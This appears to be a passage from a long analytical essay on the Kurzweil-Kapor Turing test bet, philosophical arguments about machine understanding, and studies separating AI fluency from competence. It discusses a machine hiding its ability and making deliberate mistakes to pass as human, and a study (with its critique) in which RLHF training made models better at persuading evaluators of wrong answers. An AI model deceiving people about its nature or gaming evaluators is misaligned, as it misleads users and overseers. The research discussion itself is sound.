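This objection is correct for tests of an unmodified product, but it is weaker against the bet, because whoever calls a session may select or provide the computer. A persona prompt was enough to make GPT-5 pass as human in 15-minute games, despite its training as an assistant. In *IMPersona*, fine-tuning a small model to sound like a particular person cost less than $5. Preparing a model for two hours of questioning would surely take more work, but it looks feasible for a small team. Getting permission may be harder, since a company that wants the public to trust its assistant has little reason to sponsor a successful deception.

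Money shouldn't prevent a session. Three trials need 72 hours from the judges and 54 from the foils, which would cost about $12,600 at $100 an hour, excluding the cost of organising them. The person who calls an early session has to fund it, and the Long Now Foundation need not conduct more than two before the final one. Someone might fund an early session for the publicity, though nobody would do so just to win $20,000 for charity.

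#### Knowing too much

A machine can also reveal itself by performing too well. Kurzweil predicted that a computer that reached human level would soon "soar past it", and each further advance would give a machine posing as a human more ability to hide. Making deliberate mistakes, as Turing suggested, would help, but he noted that the machine must also choose what sort of mistake to make, and a poor choice could expose it.

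Over two hours this becomes quite demanding. A machine playing a nurse from Leeds, for example, should know the usual dose of common painkillers, be a little slow with percentages and have nothing to say about topology. If the judge mentions a cousin's wedding in the first ten minutes and asks about it near the end, the machine should remember the wedding but perhaps get the month wrong. It fails if it repeats the judge's sentence word for word or forgets the cousin.

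More capable models should be better at working out what a tired nurse would know and forget. But someone has to ask a model to do this and check that it does so consistently, and companies have little commercial reason to.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Older forecasts were generally too optimistic. In the 1952 discussion, Jefferson complained that people since Descartes had expected an artificial man within "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50" years. Turing's own date for the easy test was too early, and Kapor's examples from the 1980s were also too optimistic.

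Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

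A record like this deserves some weight, but less than the number of forecasts suggests. If AI in general advances faster than people expect, predictions about mathematics, software and revenue will all be too low, just as one warm winter makes every forecast of heating bills too high. Eighteen months of such errors may therefore reflect one large surprise, and another period could bring a surprise in the other direction.

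Mathematics and revenue are also targets on which companies compete openly, and they can see every week whether they are improving. No company publishes how many hours its model can pass as human when questioned by a hostile expert. Some skills that companies do work on, such as keeping track of a long conversation and reasoning about what another person knows, should still help a model imitate a person. But general progress doesn't reliably produce better imitation, as *IMPersona* and the captioning tests showed.

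Todd's findings are therefore a good reason to expect a capable machine sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect an official pass. If Todd's record persuaded the forecaster who gave the three conditions 90%, 80% and 75% to raise the first figure to 99%, Kurzweil's chance of winning would rise only from 54% to 59%. To get near 85%, the forecaster would also have to be much more confident about the entry, the session and the votes, and Todd scored no forecasts about those.

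## Whether fluent conversation is evidence of understanding

If a machine passes the test in the Kurzweil-Kapor bet, Kurzweil wins, whatever is going on inside the machine. Many people would draw a larger conclusion, that the machine understood the conversation. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Machines converse more and more like people.
2. The best explanation for conversing like a person is understanding what is said.
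3. So machines understand more and more.

The first premise is well supported for casual judges and short chats, but much less so for expert judges. The second fails if something other than understanding explains the conversation at least as well. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because understanding might be necessary for flawless conversation but not for merely good conversation.

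People also use the word "understanding" in two senses. In the practical sense, someone understands percentages if they can use them correctly in new cases. In a richer sense, the words must also mean something to the speaker. A machine might understand in the first sense but not the second, and several of the disputes arise because people have different senses in mind.

### Turing's answer about other minds

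Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing (1950) replied that this view, taken to the extreme, means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard nobody can be sure that another person thinks either, but instead of arguing about it we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

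He then imagined an oral examination, the usual way to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner asks the machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

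A current language model could manage this exchange easily, though it has probably read Turing's paper, so an examiner should choose a different poem.

Rapaport points out that a machine may invent its reasons afterwards, which weakens such examinations. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real explanation and not more parroting. GPT-5's accounts of how it judged short-story answers were unreliable in the same way. But people also invent reasons. Some patients with surgically divided brains, for example, confidently explain actions whose real cause they don't know. Turing's examination also doesn't depend much on self-knowledge. A machine that correctly says "a spring day" wouldn't scan has applied the rules of metre to a new line,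 however it produced the original.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and proposed the imitation game as a replacement. He never claimed that winning the game proves understanding.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. He identifies the symbols only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the outgoing ones answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, so he would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word. A computer following the same rules does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concluded that it doesn't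 understand Chinese either.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought this reply assumed what it had to prove, because the only reason to believe the second system understands is that it passes the test. He argued that the English system connects the word "hamburger" to hamburgers, while the Chinese system has only rules for which symbol follows which.

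Searle's evidence that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese is no better than the fluent conversation he rejects as evidence, because it relies on what the man would report in English. If asked in Chinese whether he understands, the same man would produce a fluent "of course". The two answers come from different systems, and neither answer can settle what the other system understands.

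Searle's picture of a man with a rulebook may also mislead. Producing one token with LLaMa-3.1-405B takes about 810 billion arithmetic operations, which would take a person about 26,000 years by hand at one operation a second. Nobody can really imagine that process, which is a reason to be wary of strong intuitions about it. This doesn't refute Searle, who could say that the speed of the symbol-shuffling makes no difference.

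Searle accepted part of the second premise. If a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, he wrote, it would be rational and even irresistible to credit it with a mind. But he thought we would lose our reason for doing so if we learned that a formal program fully explained its behaviour.

Searle said that a programmed computer's understanding is zero, rather than partial. If he is right, better conversation is no progress towards understanding in the richer sense. His argument has no bearing on how soon machines will fool experts, because the man in the Chinese room is assumed to fool everyone from the start.

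### A machine that looks up every answer

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent, because they process information differently. Block's example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who compiled the conversations.

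The list needs one good reply for every sequence of messages the judge might have typed so far, and its size can be roughly estimated. A message of ten words is about 13 tokens. The Chinchilla formula puts the unpredictability of web text at 1.69 nats per token, so each message is equivalent to a choice among about 3.5 billion equally likely messages. In a five-minute game, a judge typically sends each witness four messages, so the list needs about 10³⁸ entries. By the ninth message, it needs more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's longer games, a judge would send about 44 messages in an hour, which would require around 10⁴²⁰ entries.

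So nobody will ever build this machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (February 2026), agrees but says this is beside the point, because the example concerns what intelligence is. If an unintelligent machine could in principle give all the right answers, then intelligence doesn't consist of giving the right answers.

That seems correct, but the second premise is about explanation, not definition. A machine that can't exist can't be the explanation for a real pass. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system needn't be larger than the universe to give mostly good answers. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

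In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile two views that both seem well founded. Most philosophers think passing the test can't guarantee intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full test, denying that it was intelligent would seem merely stubborn. He compared the test to a procedure from computer science in which a checker asks unpredictable questions until a bluff is extremely unlikely to succeed. No real machine can store all the answers, so one that keeps answering well must be working them out.

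Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's example for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, the example gives us no reason to look beyond behaviour when judging intelligence.

A much smaller list is a more realistic alternative to understanding as an explanation for fluent conversation. Ordinary interrogators mostly make small talk, and a few thousand prepared lines about jobs and weekends might cover much of it. Language models don't work from a list, but they could get some of the same benefit by recombining things people have often written. Unusual questions are more likely than small talk to distinguish this from understanding.

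### Dennett's short probe

Daniel Dennett argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that a short conversation can be a very strong test. His "quick-probe assumption" was that nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He compared it with a test for a great city, in which a visitor on a randomly chosen day must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly offers much else.

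A city can pass Dennett's test for a great city without being one if it prepares for the test. He noted that Great Falls, Montana, could qualify by hiring some basketball players, forty musicians and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. A probe is informative only if the candidate couldn't have prepared for it specifically, so the judge has to be skilled enough to think of an unexpected question and suspicious enough to ask it.

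Dennett tested CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the former US Secretary of State. It handled many questions about Vance's meetings and travels well. When Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, the program could not answer yes or no.

A persona prompt supplies the slang and carelessness that casual interrogators look for, and very little else. A single win against them is weak evidence of good imitation, let alone understanding. A machine as convincing as a person wins half its games, while ELIZA, which hardly anyone credits with understanding, won 23% of its five-minute games. One win therefore only about doubles the odds that a machine is as convincing as a person rather than as crude as ELIZA. Hundreds of wins rule out anything as crude as ELIZA, but they don't rule out a machine that imitates people better and still doesn't understand.

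So Dennett's argument supports the second premise only when the judges are skilled and suspicious, as they would be in the missing test with proven experts.

### Questions that need a human life

In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argued that a computer without human experience of the world would always fail a rigorous test. Over a lifetime, people build up a network of mostly unconscious associations, which what he called subcognitive questions can reveal. In a 1990 paper, he suggested asking witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. Nobody has learned the answers, but people's ratings would tend to agree. The interrogator would collect ratings from a sample of people beforehand and see which witness came closer to them. This requires no equipment during the test, unlike French's proposal to measure reaction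 times.

French thought such questions could detect even physical differences. A creature just like us except with eyes on its knees would have very different associations with long trousers and crowded corridors.

The obvious answer today is that a machine can learn these associations second-hand from text. "Flugly" contains "ugly", and the people who wrote the model's training data had reacted to names all their lives. French had begun to allow for something like this by 2012, when he wrote in *Science* that huge stores of recorded data and better ways of processing them might bring the Turing test out of retirement. Success with casual judges doesn't refute his original argument, because such judges don't ask these questions or know how people would answer them.

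The argument is also more about being human than about understanding. French imagined an island where seagulls were the only flying things anyone had seen, so the local philosophers tested for flight by checking whether radar could distinguish a thing from a seagull. A helicopter would fail this test even though it flies. A machine could likewise give a bizarre rating for "Flugly" and still understand contract law. Experts who expose a machine with questions like these have shown that it differs from people, but not necessarily that it lacks understanding.

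### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aim their argument directly at language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it notices which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, A, in the other's place.

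The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply with the sort of praise that earlier inventions received. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them.

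Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice. One response to the argument is therefore that the octopus hadn't overheard enough, since it knew only two islanders' chat, while a modern model has been trained on survival guides. This answers the practical part of the argument, but a supporter of Bender and Koller could still say that the model has learned what people write about bears without connecting the word to any animal.

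Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in reply in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. The colour-blind people who passed as having normal colour vision give this some support, since they knew how colours relate to ripeness, traffic lights and one another. But they also had other senses and could point to things around them, so their success doesn't show that text alone is enough.

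The third answer is that the argument no longer describes the systems people use. As Rapaport notes, Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Developers now also train models on images, human ratings of the models' answers, and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accepted that extra data of the right kind might let a system learn meaning.

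Rapaport finds a similar opening in a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, who explain that a model's text can't reflect a speaker's intentions because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. If so, training that included this might supply what is missing. Searle wouldn't accept this, because when he considered a robot with a camera and arms, he replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless symbols. Bender and Koller's objection is about what the machine has learned from, so better training could answer it, but no training could answer Searle's.

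### Positions in 2026

In a comment in *Nature* in February, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at UC San Diego, argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second, expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

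They defend this view, much as Turing did, by arguing that we judge other people by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They answer the objection that models lack an inner model of the world by saying, in a passage quoted on Daily Nous, that having one requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This is understanding in the practical sense, which Searle would say leaves out what matters.

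Chen and colleagues don't really infer understanding from fluency, however. Conversation is only their lowest tier, and their argument relies mostly on the expert tier. Someone could accept their conclusion and still think that a 73% win rate in five-minute chats shows very little.

#### Does knowing the mechanism defeat the evidence?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but people built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what models do without also attributing understanding to them. Maudlin makes a related point about apples. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that looked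 like apples.

Maudlin's point is sound, and it explains why the same conversation can be better evidence about a person than about a machine. Vannacci's goes too far. Token prediction explains why a model produces likely text, but not how it works out that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Similarly, knowing that a chess program picks the highest-scoring move doesn't explain how it recognises a weak king. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that we have built highly capable systems without understanding "why we were successful". Rapaport adds that "firing neurons" is a true description of what he is doing, but he is also writing an essay. If a complete account of the mechanism always made it unnecessary to attribute understanding, a complete neuroscience would make it unnecessary for people too.

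In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among pictures they have never seen, but nobody concludes that they reason abstractly. The authors also say that programs have passed Turing tests by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges, the same worry Dennett raises with his example of Great Falls.

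Their argument was weaker when they played down AI's results in mathematics as fast recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because few people had tried them. AI has since solved some of the field's most famous open problems, which many people had tried, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Such proofs are far better evidence of understanding in the practical sense than any chat, since a proof can't succeed by matching a judge's idea of a typical young internet user. But they are evidence only about mathematics, and don't show that the same model understands, for example, a grieving friend.

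#### Passing as a test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen claim less than Chen and colleagues. They suggest that the Turing test measures how human a machine seems, and measures intelligence only to the extent that people associate intelligence with being human. In 1950, failing at chess or poetry would have revealed that a machine wasn't human. Computers have since become so good at intellectual tasks that intelligence alone no longer makes them seem human. Jones and Bergen think a pass should count as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

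This weakens the link between the premises and the conclusion, because a model can become more humanlike by withholding information it could provide and less humanlike as it learns more.

Rapaport separates whether a machine passes from whether it is intelligent, and thinks that whether it passes depends on the judge. Models have convinced the general public but not, on the whole, the experts. He lists 18 things a sceptical expert might look for, among them making plans, remembering earlier conversations, acting without a prompt and caring about truth. Some of these have dated quickly, as he expected, since models now plan and carry out long tasks as agents. Caring about truth is harder to check. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary combined two men of that name, describing him as an actor, comedian and associate professor of science and technology policy.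 The sentence was fluent, and a reader who had never heard of either man would have had no reason to doubt it.

### The first-step fallacy

Even if conversation does show understanding, at least in the practical sense, steady improvement in conversation doesn't necessarily show how much of the distance to understanding remains. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, building on an idea of the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, described a "first-step fallacy": assuming that the first successes in AI lie on a continuous path to full intelligence, so that every improvement counts as progress along it. His brother Stuart compared this to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as progress towards a moon landing, even though the monkey's steady gains would end at the top of the tree.

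Extrapolation can avoid the fallacy if it predicts the same thing that was measured. Suppose that proven experts need 10 messages to catch this year's model, 20 to catch next year's and 40 to catch the one after. Predicting about 80 for the fourth is reasonable, because the past results and the prediction both concern the number of messages experts need. Someone who projected the doubling after two years would also have been right about the third model, which is a small test of the trend. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the third model was four times as close to understanding as the first.

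A forecast also depends on what produced the gains. If half the improvement came from switching to a persona prompt, a forecaster shouldn't expect the same gain next year, because that switch can only happen once.

Pointing out the fallacy removes one reason to expect AI to get there soon, but it doesn't show that getting there will take long. Dreyfus thought AI would never succeed and listed abilities that the programs of his time lacked, but as Rapaport notes, later programs acquired some of them. In 2020, GPT-2's hopeless advice about the bear might have made its approach look like a dead end. Larger models built on the same basic design later answered the question well, so GPT-2 was a step toward answering at least that question.

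There is no agreed scale for tracking understanding over time. Someone who accepts the practical sense could build one by giving successive models new problems where the fluent answer differs from the correct one, and counting how often they answer correctly. Searle would reject that scale whatever the results, because the man in the room could get a perfect score without understanding the questions.

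## Experiments that separate fluency from competence

People who talk well about a subject usually know something about it, so listeners treat fluency as a sign of competence. Language models can be fluent on a subject without being competent in it. Several teams have shown this by asking models questions where a wrong answer can sound right, then checking the answers against something other than how they sound.

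### Command of language and use of language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. English speakers know, for instance, that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, general knowledge and a sense of what other people are thinking. Working out whether five days is long enough to see New York takes functional competence.

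The distinction comes from brain research. A network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, may still be able to play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. These findings show that language and thought can be separate, though they don't show how a language model is organised inside.

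Confusing fluency with competence leads to two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that anything good at language must be good at thinking, which is how ELIZA got credit for intelligence. The other is to conclude that a model that reasons badly has learned nothing important about language.

Mahowald and colleagues judged models to be close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, but patchy in functional competence. They compared how different models continued the words "The meaning of life is". GPT-2's continuation was grammatical but made little sense, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave answers that a person might have given. Formal competence seems to have levelled off at a high level soon after GPT-2 (2019). If so, good grammar stopped being a useful measure of progress years ago. Their judgment of functional competence covers models only up to GPT-4, so it needs newer evidence.

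### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept.

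A model's misunderstandings may not follow the human pattern, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it tried to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that they didn't. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would be unlikely to make it.

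The full test covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write an example on request, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models failed. The figures for each subject are simple averages over the seven models.

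| Concepts | Judging examples | Writing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published figure for judging examples is 0.55, about twice the one in the table, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that this inflates the result. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, but the post also halves the other two columns, which the researchers had not doubled.

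The post's other objections are more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the test to people, and plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples, so the problem wasn't simply that definitions were too easy a requirement. But without human scores, we can't tell how far the models fell short of people.

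The differences between subjects suggest that some of the tasks were simply hard. Game theory was the subject in which the models were best at judging examples and worst at writing them. A typical writing task was to produce a three-by-three payoff table with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses) and sometimes no repeated numbers. Someone who understands the concept could still make a mistake doing that. The psychology labels are debatable in a different way, because they depend on the majority opinion of three psychologists about Reddit posts.

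#### Models that disagree with themselves

A second experiment avoids most of these problems because it needs no outside labels. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of the concepts, then judged in a separate query whether its own text fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

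A third experiment casts doubt on this apparent rapid improvement. Models wrote new questions based on a standard benchmark, answered them and marked the answers. o3-mini marked answers wrongly 33% of the time, compared with only 23% for GPT-4o.

One of these disagreements shows how hard they are to interpret. A Claude model made up a question in which someone says at a family reunion, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two people are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. The answer was right, because the brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people in the question, are third cousins. Mancoridis and colleagues count this marking error as misunderstanding too, since a marker who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. But it could also have been a slip,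 which people often make with cousins.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this benchmark with 2026 models. Related tests suggest that the gap between explaining and doing has narrowed but not closed.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had models compete in a simulated market where firms choose locations. GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies in up to a third of cases but carried one out only once in 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in its best condition it described the right strategy in 7 of 27 cases and carried one out in 7 of 27. The paper counts this as closing the gap, but its figures imply that GPT-5-mini failed to act on 4 of its 7 correct descriptions, so the equal totals don't show that it was doing what it had described.

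An earlier study found that larger models got more answers right, but their reasoning did not improve as much. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) is more encouraging, finding that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models.

A model may have an ability even when it fails to apply what it knows. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on stories about what people know. For example, Sam might carry a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. One question asks whether Sam knows the milk is sour, and another asks whether Sam will pay or complain. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the first type right but only 28.9% of the second. Guessing would give 50%, so its errors were systematic, probably because it predicted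 what someone who knew about the milk would do.

Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the accuracy of its predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model already had the relevant fact but wasn't using it. Showing it solved examples instead raised prediction accuracy to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether a character had behaved reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

These results give a subject specialist questioning a witness a reason to ask for a worked case instead of an explanation. They are a weaker guide to the best current models because most of the systems tested were small or old.

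### Wrong answers that persuade

The people judging an answer can also be the problem. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the main model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they're true.

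*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the result with two small models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

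Training raised evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers about the stories before training and 65% afterwards. With a second, more general reward model, that rate rose from 47% to 70%, and for wrong programs it rose from 30% to 48%. In one of these comparisons, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators hadn't become lazy.

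Training made the wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. Afterwards, it stuck to its position and invented better evidence, such as statistics with plausible sources. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few quick tests.

#### What went wrong with the training

Researchers often cited this as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that in 86–88% of cases the answer was no longer in the text. They also found that the reward model was never given the story, so training could only teach the model to sound right.

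When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They fixed only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that many developers shorten texts to save computing power and that real evaluators don't have time to read long sources either.

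The criticism badly weakens the claim about ordinary training, but not the finding that the evaluators were persuaded. If anything, it separates fluency from competence more clearly, because the model learned to argue persuasively even though it usually hadn't been shown the relevant part of the story during training. The evaluators were experienced readers and had the story in front of them, but to read all of it in three minutes they would have had to read well over a thousand words a minute.

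### Readers who think they know the author

Readers also bring opinions about AI to a text. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of two passages on the same topic. Both came from drafts by one student, who had used Baidu's chatbot for the first and written the second himself. The AI passage was clearly structured but cited research that didn't exist. The human one was lively and full of familiar examples, but opinionated and weakly argued.

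Nobody told the students which passage was written by a human and which by an AI, but at least 90% guessed correctly. Most preferred the human passage. Those students often praised its logic when they were actually describing how smoothly it read, and they missed the structure of the AI passage. Students who preferred the AI passage praised its evidence, which was fabricated.

Some of the students heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before rating the passages. They rated the human passage lower than the other students did (3.78 against 4.20), but rated the AI passage about the same. The lecture seems to have made them notice the weak reasoning in the human text.

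In a follow-up with 233 students, Cun and colleagues tried to show that opinions about AI's logic drive the ratings. They report a significant link and conclude that people who think well of AI's reasoning rate its writing higher. In their table of averages, however, the students who rated the AI passage lower had the better opinion of AI's logic, so either the labels are swapped or the effect runs the other way. The study also used only one pair of passages. It provides reasonable evidence that readers mistake style for logic but doesn't reliably show which prejudice causes which rating.

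### Why polish misleads in both directions

Polished writing from a person is a useful clue that the content is accurate, because people who take care over their sentences have often taken care over their facts. Suppose polished answers from people are right 80% of the time, while a model's answers are all polished but right 65% of the time. A reader who judges the model as they would a person will trust it too much, while a reader who believes AI produces smooth nonsense might expect 40% and reject many correct answers. Both readers are judging by polish, and they would have to check some answers to learn the true figure.

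In Russell and colleagues' study, practised editors recognised AI articles largely by their style. Polish can therefore help identify who wrote an article, but it is a poor guide to whether the article is true.

### Competence that doesn't depend on an impression

The reverse case is a system that is plainly competent but isn't convincing as a person. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

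*The Exponential Time Refutation*, by Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In Fortnow's account, the result came with a proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

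Lean accepts a proof if every step is valid and rejects it otherwise, regardless of style. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is much less work than judging the argument. None of the failures described above could have produced these results. For example, a model that could explain algorithms but not construct one would not have produced a proof that Lean accepts.

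Yet the models that have passed as ordinary people mostly needed a persona prompt to do it, and proving theorems doesn't train a model to make small talk the way a person would. Nobody appears to have published a Turing test of the models behind these proofs, so the comparison is between different systems. Those models might pass easily, but the result wouldn't change the quality of their proofs.

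### Checks that tell the two apart

The simplest way to check for competence is to pose new cases. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the boat holds all three, one trip is enough, and anyone who still describes seven crossings is reciting the original solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on slightly altered versions of familiar puzzles, and all of them sometimes repeated the old reasoning. Newer models had improved, but often only on the original versions. Those results are over a year old, and altered puzzles stop being new once they are published and models train on them.

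Another check is to ask the same thing in different ways. Suppose a model gives a supplier a 50% chance of failing, and gives a project a 70% chance of being late if the supplier fails and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of delay must be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20%, or 45%. If the model gives 60% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong, however convincing its explanations are.

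*Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this kind of test to seven frontier models. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Question wordings that drew out more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers. Length, too, can therefore make an answer look more careful than it is. Consistency is also an imperfect measure, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. People contradict themselves about probabilities as well, so an interrogator who catches a witness doing it hasn't shown that the witness is a machine.

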